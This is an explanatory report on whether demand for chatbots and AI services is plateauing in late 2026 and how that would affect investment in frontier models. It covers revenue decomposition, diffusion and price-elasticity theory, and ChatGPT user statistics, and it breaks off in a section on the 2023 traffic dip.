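# Whether demand for chatbots and AI services will plateau, and what that would do to investment in frontier models

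## What a plateau in AI demand means and how demand pays for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google. Much of the cost is compute, meaning the computing work, or the chips that do it, needed to train, test and run the models. The companies pay for compute partly with revenue and partly with capital from investors, who invest because they expect the revenue to grow. If demand for chatbots and other AI services levelled off, the companies could count on less of both. This report considers how likely that is and how far it would slow the development of better models.

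The question is current in December 2026 because OpenAI's revenue has reportedly stopped growing. Its annualized revenue (revenue over a short recent period, scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and some 20% below plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Yet ChatGPT had gained some 300 million weekly users since February, for a total of about 1.2 billion, according to figures in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). It is less clear whether ChatGPT was still gaining users during the two months of flat revenue, since OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) already put the number at 1.2 billion at the end of September.

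### Five quantities that can level off

In economics, demand is the amount of a good that buyers would take at each possible price. It differs from the amount sold. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day for free may drop it at $10 a month, and a firm may want twice the capacity its supplier can offer, which sales figures would not show. Demand plateaus when its growth falls to near zero and stays there. Because nobody can observe demand directly, arguments about a plateau are in practice about five other quantities: users, paying subscribers, tokens, revenue and revenue growth.

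Companies most often announce weekly active users, the number of people who use a product at least once in a week, whether or not they pay. This count is rough because people with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, which OpenAI's own study acknowledges, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026). About one weekly ChatGPT user in twelve is a paying subscriber, by Faisal's figures. Tokens, units of text about three quarters of an English word long, measure how much work the models do. A programmer with a team of AI agents may well use more tokens in a day than a casual user does in a year. Revenue is the money this use brings in, and revenue growth is its rate of change.

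Loose wording causes trouble with the last two. Forlini writes that OpenAI's revenue growth "has plateaued", which literally means that revenue was still growing at a steady rate. Revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, and continued growth at that rate would multiply it fivefold in a year. But the *Journal*'s sources said that revenue itself had stopped rising, so growth had dropped to about zero. Growth can also slow for years without any plateau. A company that adds $10 billion of revenue every year grows by 100% when it goes from $10 billion to $20 billion, and then by 50%, 33% and 25% in the next three years. A missed target is not a plateau either. OpenAI had meant to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was still just short of it in July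 2026, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users*, but its audience was still growing.

### What the companies sell

AI companies sell four main things. Consumers buy subscriptions, which give them better models and higher limits than the free version for a fixed monthly fee. Firms buy seats, which are subscriptions for their employees. Developers buy metered access, paying by the token for requests their own software sends to a model. Advertisers buy the attention of chatbot users, most of whom pay nothing. The mix varies by company. Anthropic earns its money largely from businesses, while OpenAI has the bigger consumer audience and a young advertising business, which a spokesperson described to Forlini as "scaling rapidly".

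凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese account of OpenAI's developer conference in September, gives an idea of how finely the company now divides its buyers. OpenAI introduced a $500 subscription with 25 times the allowance of its Plus plan and reopened one at $200. For developers, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which is close in ability to GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price, and a fast setting for Astra that offers up to eight times the speed at six times the price. Firms that have committed to spend a set amount with OpenAI can now use that money to buy software from 32 partner companies. Subscribers can also use their ChatGPT allowance inside the products of 16 partners. This last offer may shift some use that developers might have paid for by the token to a flat monthly fee, so token use could rise without increasing revenue.

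These products give a simple way to take revenue apart:

revenue = (users × paying share × price) + (business customers × spending per customer) + advertising

For businesses on metered access, spending per customer is the number of tokens used times the price per token. The table follows an invented company over two years. For simplicity, all its business customers pay by the token.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
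|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,300 |
| Paying share | 10% | 8% |
| Average price per subscriber | $200 | $190 |
| **Subscription revenue** | **$20,000** | **$19,760** |
| Business customers | 10 | 11 |
| Tokens per business customer | 100 million | 300 million |
| Price per million tokens | $20 | $6 |
| **Business revenue** | **$20,000** | **$19,800** |
| Advertising revenue per user | $1.00 | $1.10 |
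| **Advertising revenue** | **$1,000** | **$1,430** |
| **Total revenue** | **$41,000** | **$40,990** |

In the second year, the company has 30% more users, its business customers use more than three times as many tokens, and advertising is up 43%, yet revenue is down by ten dollars. The new users were less willing to pay than the early ones, so 300 extra users brought only four extra subscribers, and the fall in token prices cancelled out the entire rise in token use. The company has to pay for its next model out of revenue, which has not grown, even though its user and token counts look like a boom.

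It matters which term of the sum has stalled. Landymore, citing the *Journal*, reports that people inside OpenAI blame the stall on customers who have not raised their spending. Another hundred million free users would do little to end it, except through advertising. Landymore also says that OpenAI calculates annualized revenue by adding income from active subscriptions to a projection of metered use, though the company declined to explain its method to Forlini. If Landymore is right, the figure would immediately reflect a few weeks of lighter use by big customers, or a recovery.

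### Other reasons why a company's revenue may stop growing

One company's revenue can stall without the market reaching a plateau, because buyers may have moved to a competitor. Forlini attributes part of OpenAI's stall to the poor reception of its latest model, GPT-6.2, and notes that Google's new Neon model was gaining share on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models. A few months earlier, Anthropic had slipped. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion was a poor result because it was up "only" 45% in three months, and blamed models that had lost ground to OpenAI's (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the document that Anthropic filed before it sold shares to the public). The two episodes look more like customers switching to whichever model is best at the time than like customers losing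 interest. Settling the question would require adding up all suppliers' revenue for the same months, which isn't possible yet because the fourth quarter is not over.

The time of year can also affect use. Mowshowitz mentions claims that use falls in the third quarter, which covers the summer holidays. That might explain some of Anthropic's slower growth, but it can hardly explain OpenAI's figures for October and November, which are in the fourth quarter.

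A shortage of computing capacity can also hold revenue down, because the supplier cannot meet all the demand. This happened to Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Demand strained its supply of compute even as its annualized revenue rose from roughly $14 billion in February to $47 billion by the time it confidentially filed initial papers for a stock market listing, according to the news aggregator Particle News. Prices help distinguish a shortage from a plateau. A company short of capacity can hold or raise its prices while it rations use, whereas a company in a plateau has idle chips and a reason to discount.

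Two months are too short to establish a lasting plateau. The usual way to remove seasonal noise is to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, but for a company that has been growing very fast, this hides a stall for a long time. If revenue triples between December and September and then stops growing, it will still be about double the previous year's level the following March. Anyone dating a plateau therefore needs the monthly figures as well as the annual comparison, and has to accept some false alarms.

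### What compute is for

Developers first train a model on a very large body of data and then refine it for particular kinds of task, a stage called post-training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) attributes recent gains in ability to both stages and to a third use of computing power, in which the finished model works through intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers also run many experiments around the big training runs to see which ideas are worth the expense. The rest of the computing power goes to inference, which means running the finished model to serve users.

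In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that most of that spending went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving customers. On that estimate, serving customers took less than $3 billion of compute, which is under a fifth of revenue.

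In a shortfall, research would be easier to cut than inference. A company that cut its spending on inference would have to turn customers away the same day, but it could cancel experiments or delay a training run and lose no revenue for months. Companies would still resist cutting research, because it produces the next frontier model. Mowshowitz thinks the core of Anthropic's business plan is AI that helps build its own successors, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A company that believes this will cut nearly everything else before research.

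### From demand to progress

Put in order, the steps by which demand could affect the pace of AI development are these:

demand → revenue → investors' expectations → capital → compute → pace of progress

How much revenue demand brings in depends on prices, as the invented company showed, and investors judge that revenue against what they have already assumed. PitchBook (2026), a firm that gathers data on private companies, estimated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, with gross margins (the part of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40% to 50%, to justify the $965 billion at which investors valued it before its listing. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to $67 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow to between five and seven times that level. PitchBook also estimates that a gross margin below 35% would reduce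 the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. When Anthropic went public in November, investors valued it even more highly, at about $1.5 trillion by Landymore's account. At that valuation, revenue could disappoint investors even while growing, if it grew more slowly than they assumed.

Disappointed investors supply less capital, or ask for a larger share of the company in return. OpenAI was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round even before the *Journal*'s story, and Forlini suggests slower revenue growth as one possible reason. Capital pays for compute, which the companies order years ahead. The figure in Forlini's (2026) *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* is lower than Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion, evidently because they count different things, but on either figure Anthropic has committed to spend many times its present annual revenue. Compute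 spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI. A company with revenue of 100 and a compute bill of 50 has 50 left for other costs. If the bill triples within a year while revenue stays flat, the company must find 50 from somewhere else to cover compute, plus the money for salaries.

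The last step, from compute to progress, is the least certain. Bengio and colleagues describe the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centers as a bet that computing power will continue to matter. They think progress to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent rate or speed up dramatically. They say shortages of data or energy might slow it, while AI that does AI research might speed it up. A shortage of money might also slow progress, but the effect would depend on how much progress comes from more compute and how much from better ideas.

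The steps also form a loop, because better models attract more demand and a weak model reduces it, as GPT-6.2 seems to have done. So when revenue and progress slow down together, it is hard to tell which caused the other.

### The case for a plateau and the case against

The strongest argument for a plateau is that the revenue that pays for frontier research could stay flat for years even as use of AI keeps rising. People try chatbots because they are new, and once the novelty fades they keep using them for habitual tasks such as looking things up, drafting letters and getting help with homework. The free version does these well enough, which would explain why eleven in twelve weekly ChatGPT users pay nothing. Similarly, firms install a competent chatbot for customers and another for staff, automate some simple paperwork, and then find that the harder jobs require changes in how people work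 that software can't make for them. Once a model is good enough for a given job, a better one is worth little extra for that job, and the buyer starts to look for a cheaper one. Suppliers offer cheaper models themselves, as OpenAI did with a model nearly as good as its best at a fifth of the price. If a developer moved all its work to that model, it would have to use five times as many tokens for OpenAI to earn the same revenue from it.

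The opposing view is that "good enough" describes only the jobs that buyers have thought of so far. People expect to pay little or nothing for a chatbot that answers questions, because it competes with search engines, but a firm might pay far more for an agent that finishes a day's programming, because the alternative is a programmer's salary. Each improvement in the models lets agents do more kinds of work. On this view, casual users can be expected not to pay and prices for old abilities to collapse, since the money is in the new ones. A $500 subscription is some evidence for this, and so is the fact that a commentator could call 45% growth in three months a poor quarter. OpenAI says that it is "still in the very early stages" of realizing the technology's economic potential, though any company seeking funds would say so. Outsiders can test the claim by checking whether customers who have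 had AI for a year or two are spending more on it than when they began, and whether the increase is going to work that earlier models could not do.

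## Theory: why demand might level off and why it might keep growing

Economists and marketing researchers have long had theories of why sales of a new product level off, and the theories differ over what limits revenue. The product may run out of new customers. People may keep using it but refuse to pay for improvements. Or it may become so cheap that buyers spend less on it even while using far more. Nobody developed these theories for chatbots, and each holds constant something that AI companies keep changing.

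### Diffusion and novelty

Marketing researchers still use a model of how products spread that Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, tested on sales of eleven household goods. Its basic assumption is that the timing of a person's first purchase depends on how many others have already bought. Some people buy because of outside influences such as advertising and news coverage, and others imitate people they know. If F is the share of the eventual market that has already adopted the product, then the remaining people adopt it at a yearly rate of

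p + q × F

where p stands for outside influence and q for imitation. At launch F is zero and only p matters. As F grows, imitation takes over and adoption speeds up, but fewer people remain who could still adopt. The number of new adopters therefore rises, peaks and falls. The peak comes at

T = ln(q/p) / (p + q)

Across many earlier products, p averages about 0.03 and q about 0.38. The ratio q/p is then 12.7, and dividing its natural logarithm, 2.54, by p + q, or 0.41, gives a peak after about 6.2 years.

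Demand can keep growing after the number of new adopters peaks. A chatbot company earns money from everyone who keeps using the product, including those who joined years ago, whereas a television maker's sales fall as soon as new adoption does, because households keep a television for years. With these values of p and q, 46% of the market has adopted by the peak, so the number of users can still more than double, although it grows more slowly each year.

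It will only double if people stay, however, and in Bass's model nobody leaves. Many people try a chatbot out of curiosity and then drop it. The number of active users is the sum of all past arrivals, each group multiplied by the share of it that remains:

active users = sum over past years of (arrivals in that year × share of them still using the product)

Suppose that a service has a potential market of 1,000 million people, who arrive according to the Bass model with the average values of p and q. Everyone uses the service during the year in which they first try it, and 40% continue after that. In millions, the result is:

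| End of year | Have ever tried it | Newcomers that year | Active users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 49 | 64 |
| 4 | 233 | 83 | 143 |
| 6 | 439 | 108 | 241 |
| 8 | 652 | 103 | 322 |
| 10 | 813 | 72 | 368 |
| 12 | 909 | 41 | 388 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |

Fading novelty lowers the ceiling here from 1,000 million to 400 million, while saturation slows growth as the number of users nears that ceiling. For a company that wants to grow again, keeping 60% of people instead of 40% would raise the ceiling by half without any new customers, whereas more advertising would only bring the company to the old ceiling sooner. What people do with the product probably affects whether they stay. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025) describes users first trying a chatbot because it is new, then getting help inside the software they already work with, and finally delegating whole jobs to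 an agent. An agent that does part of someone's job is much harder to give up than a chat window they open now and then.

Bass's best-known forecast was close. In 1966, with three years of sales figures, he predicted that sales of color televisions would peak in 1968 at 6.7 million. They peaked that year at a slightly lower level. Manufacturers had expected more and had built capacity for 14 million picture tubes, much of which went unused. Krishnan, Feng and Jain (2023) recount this case in *Peak sales time prediction in new product sales* and test how far a manager can rely on such forecasts. For 18 products, including video recorders, desktop computers and smartphones, they fitted the Bass model to the first five years of sales, then to the first six, and so on up to the actual peak. Sales peaked between 7 years (Fitbit) and 20 years (video recorders) after launch. Forecasts were better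 when the data were less noisy and covered more years. In their regression, doubling the number of years cut the error in the predicted date by a little more than half. They used at least five years of annual sales for each forecast, and ChatGPT turned four at the end of November.

Nobody has well-established values of p and q for AI either. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026), a paper on how diffusion can lead to booms and busts, notes that few quantitative diffusion models of AI exist. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives q = 0.8 for voice and AI input, but takes that value from a 2022 study, which is too early to reflect much use of ChatGPT. With that q and the usual p, new adoption peaks after 4.0 years, compared with 6.2 years for the average q. Counting from ChatGPT's release, it would have peaked in November 2026 on the higher value of q and would peak in early 2029 on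 the average one. People can therefore choose parameters for a Bass curve to explain OpenAI's stall or to dismiss it.

A more basic objection is that the Bass model fixes the size of the market and the quality of the product at the start, while both change with each AI model release. An agent that writes software can find buyers in companies that had no use for a chatbot, and a better chatbot may win back people who tried the old one and left. Extensions of the Bass model give each generation of a product its own wave of buyers, but a forecaster must still guess how many people an unreleased generation will attract. A fitted curve can therefore show, at most, that demand for today's product is near its ceiling.

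### Adequate quality

Whether the next model raises the limit on demand depends on whether buyers have a use for the improvement. Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, thought they often don't. His study of disk drives found that established companies kept improving their products for their best customers until the products exceeded what most customers needed, which business writers call overshoot. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes how this lets newcomers sell something simpler and cheaper at the bottom of the market. In AI, the cheaper product might be a small model from the same company or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Customers would keep buying, but the effect on frontier companies would be much like that of a plateau, because sales of cheaper models bring in little money for the next training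 run.

A buyer gains from a better model when

extra value > extra price

In routine work, the more accurate a model already is, the less a firm can gain from a better one. Suppose a firm uses AI to sort 10,000 customer emails a month, and each mistake costs 50 cents to fix. One model sorts 97% of them correctly for $40 a month, and another sorts 99% correctly for $200. The better model avoids 200 mistakes, which saves $100, but it costs $160 more, so the firm stays with the cheaper one. If each mistake cost $5, the better model would save $1,000 and the firm would switch. But at 50 cents a mistake, even if the firm got the 99% model at no extra cost, the remaining 100 mistakes would cost it only $50 a month, so it would pay at most $50 more for a model that made none.

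Long tasks are different, because one mistake can spoil the whole job. If an agent must get 100 steps right in a row and gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes the job with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, worth $45 a month to the firm with the emails, turns an agent that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s, if its accuracy per step is a:

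H = ln(s) / ln(a)

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error; at 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. The paper concludes that tests with short questions can give a false impression of slowing progress. If buyers pay for the length of the job, as employers pay for hours, spending more on better models may be worthwhile even when scores on short tests hardly move.

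The formula assumes that accuracy per step stays constant and that an agent never corrects its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found the first assumption false in experiments that asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because models that could see their earlier mistakes made more of them. Models that reason before answering did not make more mistakes after seeing earlier ones, and the best of these in 2025, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

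The size of the compounding effect is uncertain for longer and more realistic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. On this assumption, an agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time is 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes. Ord later argued instead, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the risk falls during a task, so agents do better on very long tasks than the constant-risk model predicts and worse on short ones. With Ord's new curve and its typical parameter, the same agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half a minute. Another curve fits the data slightly better and gives a figure about twenty times longer, so Ord considers the task length for 99% reliability very uncertain.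 Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of this kind cannot show whether the risk falls at all, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve. In Zhao's experiments with two open models, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate even on the first steps, which were the same in both versions.

The calculation 0.99^100 gives the right direction but is a poor guide to how much a particular improvement is worth. Companies that need 99% reliability may be able to use agents only for very small jobs for now. Better models could therefore unlock a great deal of demand, but there is no good way to tell how much better they must be.

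Overshoot may be less common than Christensen believed. *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports interviews with experts on 77 cases that Christensen and a co-author had given as examples of the theory. In 60 of them (78%), the experts did not think that established companies had exceeded their customers' needs, and only seven cases fitted all four of the elements that the researchers looked for. Needs often grew along with performance. When local computer networks became faster, for instance, customers found ways to use the extra speed. Opinions about old cases, sometimes from a single expert, are weak evidence, but the theory did badly even on examples that its own author had chosen.

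Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, connect the question to training budgets. In their model, each buyer has a minimum quality below which an AI model is of no use, and the price a company can charge depends on how many buyers' minimums its model has passed. The highest possible price for a model of quality q is proportional to

(1 − q^(−γ)) / γ

where γ (gamma) describes how the minimums are distributed. At γ = −1, price rises in a straight line with quality. At γ = 0, where the formula becomes ln(q), each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. Above zero, each doubling adds less than the one before and the price approaches a ceiling, so γ above zero is adequate quality in its purest form.

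Hao and Merrill then calculate that recent growth in training spending would be the most profitable course if γ were about −0.77, at which each doubling of quality adds 1.7 times as much to the price as the previous one. That is a demanding condition, close to the straight line. At γ = 0, their starting guess, companies are already spending too much on training to maximize profit. One reason the true value might be as low as −0.77 is that a slight gain in accuracy could make many long tasks feasible at once. However, the model has only one seller. A company with close rivals can't charge the full value of its product, although it may also lose its customers if it stops improving.

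### Price and quantity

The price of AI of a given quality has been falling fast, and the effect of that on revenue depends on price elasticity, the percentage change in quantity bought for a one percent change in price. Written as a positive number ε (epsilon), and assumed constant, it means that quantity varies as price^(−ε). Spending is price times quantity, so spending varies as price^(1−ε). A tenfold price cut then has these effects:

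| ε | Quantity | Spending | Spending after a second tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | × 5 | × 0.5 | × 0.25 |
| 1.0 | × 10 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.3 | × 20 | × 2 | × 4 |

Small differences in elasticity produce large differences in revenue because prices fall so far. The invented company in the previous section, whose business customers used 3.3 times as many tokens in total after a 70% price cut, had an elasticity of just under 1. If the cost of producing a token falls in step with its price, gross profit changes by the same factor as revenue, so a company whose customers have an elasticity of 0.7 still earns less gross profit after a price cut. Some measured elasticities for cloud computing are above 1 and others are below it, according to *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026).

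People who expect spending on AI to keep growing often appeal to the Jevons paradox. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain use up its coal faster, though many people hoped they would make it last longer. When a furnace needs less coal, iron becomes more profitable to make, new capital enters the trade, the price of iron falls and people buy more of it. Eventually the extra furnaces burn more coal than the efficient ones save. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal needed for a ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total coal use had risen tenfold, so iron output must have risen more than thirtyfold. Efficiency can hardly have been the only cause in the age of railways and iron ships, so the elasticity of demand cannot be calculated from the Scottish figures.

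The paradox requires an elasticity above 1. If an AI company finds a way to produce each answer with a tenth of the compute and cuts its price in proportion, total use of compute rises only if customers ask for more than ten times as many answers. Growth in token use alone doesn't establish the paradox, because a price cut increases token use at any elasticity above zero. *State of AI* (2026), a study of use on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning an elasticity below 1, but treats the surge in tokens on cheap models as some evidence for the paradox.

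Jevons thought that more efficient heating would reduce coal use in homes, an exception that defenders of his paradox seldom mention. Households burned about a third of the nation's coal, mostly in open grates that wasted four fifths of the heat, but a family has little use for more heat than it takes to warm a room. Casual chatbot users may resemble those households, since someone who asks for a recipe does not want ten because the price has fallen. Companies that can put cheap AI into their own products are more like the ironmasters, who burned more coal in total as their furnaces became more efficient.

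Elasticity also tends to fall as a market fills up. *AI and Jobs* (Bessen, 2018) explains this by treating demand as a list of possible uses, each worth a certain amount to the buyer, who pays for every use worth more than the price. A price cut adds many new uses when the price is high but few when it is low, because the buyer is already paying for most of them. Bessen estimated that the elasticity of demand in the United States fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

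The effect on spending is easy to calculate if the values of the uses follow an exponential distribution, one of the shapes that Bessen considers. Let the average use be worth $1. The elasticity then happens to equal the price in dollars:

| Price per use | Share of possible uses that buyers pay for | Elasticity | Spending per 100 possible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | 5% | 3.0 | $15 |
| $1.00 | 37% | 1.0 | $37 |
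| $0.30 | 74% | 0.3 | $22 |
| $0.10 | 90% | 0.1 | $9 |

As the price falls, spending rises until the price reaches $1 and then shrinks, although use keeps growing throughout. A supplier early in this decline would see the Jevons effect and might order chips expecting it to continue. Cotton took generations to pass from the first phase to the second. AI prices are falling much faster, so for any fixed set of uses the change could come within a few years.

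The main objection to reasoning from elasticities is that the set of uses can grow. Bessen notes that new technology can create new products with their own demand. In AI, this happens whenever a model becomes able to do something that earlier ones could not. A record of falling prices and rising use combines the effects of lower prices and new capabilities. An analyst who attributes all the growth to lower prices will overestimate the elasticity and expect too much growth from the next price cut.

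The paradox can also fail because AI is only part of what the buyer pays for. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), a paper on using AI to evaluate work, lists several conditions under which cheaper evaluation would not lead to much more of it, including a lack of unmet demand, legal limits on automation, and integration and review costs that exceed the price of the AI. Suppose a firm pays 10 cents for an AI summary of a contract and $9.90 for a lawyer to check it. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, a checked summary costs $9.91 instead of $10.00. Even if the firm's demand for checked summaries has an elasticity of 1.3, it will order only about 1% more, and its spending on AI will fall by about 90%.

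A better model might raise revenue much more than a cheaper one. If it cost a dollar per summary, ten times the old price, but made so few mistakes that the lawyer needed only half the time, a usable summary would cost $5.95. The firm would order nearly twice as many, and its spending on AI would rise almost twentyfold. A frontier company can therefore gain more by reducing checking time than by cutting prices, at least in work where checking is most of the cost.

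### Slow reorganization

Checking is one of many costs that buyers bear. To get much out of AI, a firm may have to put its records in order, retrain staff, change who approves what, and drop procedures that made sense when people did the work. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) study how such investments affect productivity statistics. If ten of a firm's 100 employees spend a year redesigning its work around a new technology, output falls by a tenth, and the firm appears less productive because statisticians do not count the redesign as a product. Later, output rises above its old level with the same staff, and the statistics exaggerate the improvement because they leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs in the shape of a J.

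Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this reasoning to computer hardware and software in the United States. With the hidden investment included, productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. In an earlier version of the paper, from 2018, they also looked at AI-related investment and found that its effects on measured productivity were small but growing.

The J-curve describes productivity, so applying it to demand for AI requires a further inference. A reorganizing firm may hold its AI spending flat for a year or two because it has bought as much as its old procedures can absorb, then buy far more once the new ones are in place. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* reports, for example, that individual physicians took up AI scribes, which write notes of their consultations, within months, while hospitals and clinics needed 18 to 24 months to rearrange their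 paperwork around them. If other industries follow this pattern, a pause in business spending after early adoption need not mean that demand has peaked.

People can use this argument to explain away any stall. Anyone who wants to believe in future growth can attribute a flat year to reorganization, but some firms will finish reorganizing and need no more AI than before. Even if the stall is only a pause, two years of it could hurt the builders of frontier models. That is a short time in the history of a technology, but compute suppliers will expect payment whether or not the builders' customers are ready.

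### Observations that would tell the theories apart

Each explanation of a stall in revenue leads to different expectations about what customers do:

| Explanation | What outsiders should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Saturation | Few first-time users, even in countries where the product arrived late. People who joined earlier stay as long as they used to. |
| Fading novelty | Plenty of first-time users, most of whom leave within weeks or months. |
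| Adequate quality | Customers stay and use as many tokens as before, but on cheaper models. New releases at higher prices sell poorly. |
| Inelastic demand | When the price of an unchanged model falls, customers use more of it but spend less in total. |
| Slow reorganization | Spending is flat at firms that are still changing how they work and rises at firms that have finished. |

Total users and total revenue are not enough to distinguish these cases. Saturation and fading novelty both flatten the number of users, and telling them apart requires records that track people from the month they joined. Adequate quality and inelastic demand are harder to distinguish, because under either one token use can grow while revenue does not. Selling a new model at the old price tests whether buyers value quality, and cutting the price of an old model tests elasticity. Companies usually change price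 and quality together, so neither effect can be isolated. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Sol is closer than most to a clean test of elasticity, because the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a lower price.

OpenAI's stall may have happened because customers found existing models good enough. It would support that explanation if they left for a cheaper model of about the same quality. Losing them to a rival's better model would be evidence that adequate quality isn't the complete explanation, since those customers still cared about quality. Reports of the stall don't include enough detail about where the money went to show which happened.

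## Usage and payment records: how many people use and pay for chatbots

OpenAI does not publish a regular series of user numbers. It gives out a round figure every few months, often alongside a product launch or a funding round, and anyone who wants a history of ChatGPT's growth has to assemble it from those:

| Date | Weekly users (millions) | Added per month since the previous figure (millions) | Growth per month |
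|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 | | |
| August 2024 | 200 | 11 | 8% |
| November 2024 | almost 350 | 50 | 21% |
| March 2025 | 500 | 38 | 9% |
| July 2025 | 700 | 50 | 9% |
| October 2025 | 800 | 50 | 7% |
| February 2026 | 900 | 20 | 2% |
| July 2026 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| September 2026 | 1,200 | 100 | 10% |
| December 2, 2026 | 1,200 | about 0 | about 0% |

The figures for both Novembers and for July 2025 come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. The August 2024 and March 2025 figures are from company statements quoted in *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (Willison, 2024) and Willison (2025), respectively. The October figure is from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026), and the February 2026 figure is from OpenAI's *Scaling AI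 for everyone* (2026). The growth rates are calculated as if each figure were from the end of its month, except October's, which is from the start.

The number of ChatGPT users grew by at least 7% a month until October 2025, then by about 2% a month for the next ten months. In August and September 2026, ChatGPT seems to have gained 200 million users, as many as in the previous ten months, and the announced number has hardly changed since. This looks more like a slowdown followed by a second wave than the smooth S-curve of the Bass model. The second wave came around when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

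The second wave of growth may be smaller than it looks. CTV News pointed out that OpenAI's July 31 announcement of a billion users covered all its products, including its programming tool Codex. OpenAI later said that ChatGPT alone reached a billion in August, and described the September figure as "our collective 1.2B weekly users", according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Rounding could also halve the gain, if "more than a billion" meant 1.05 billion and "1.2 billion" meant 1.15 billion.

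The same vagueness makes it hard to say whether ChatGPT's audience was still growing this autumn, while OpenAI's revenue was flat. According to the research firm Sacra, an OpenAI executive said on November 2 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 1 billion two months earlier. If September's figure covered all products and November's covered only ChatGPT, ChatGPT was probably still growing in October. A month after the executive's statement, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, put the number at "more than 1.2 billion", a figure so rounded that ChatGPT could have gained another 100 million users without changing it.

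Comparisons over about a year are safer. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 250% between August 2024 and July 2025, and by 50% between October 2025 and September 2026. The slowdown is much milder when measured in people, with 500 million users gained in the first period and 400 million in the second. Part of the earlier gain may come from a change in what OpenAI counts. People have been able to use ChatGPT without an account since April 2024, and Chatterji and colleagues describe the 2023 count as logged-in users but the July 2025 count as total users. They say that logged-out users were a minority but don't give their number.

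OpenAI's internal target was a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Even if ChatGPT had kept adding 50 million a month, as it did in mid-2025, it would have missed that target by just over a month, reaching a billion in early February 2026. The slowdown in growth accounts for the other six months of the delay. It may have been sharper than the table shows, because OpenAI disclosed in April that ChatGPT had already reached 900 million in December, according to ICTbusiness' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. If so, ChatGPT grew by only 1.5% a month between December and July.

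### The dip of 2023

In the summer of 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, people first claimed that its growth had ended. Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, reported that visits to the site fell by about a tenth in June and kept falling until August. Some commentators blamed fading novelty, and others blamed the school holidays.

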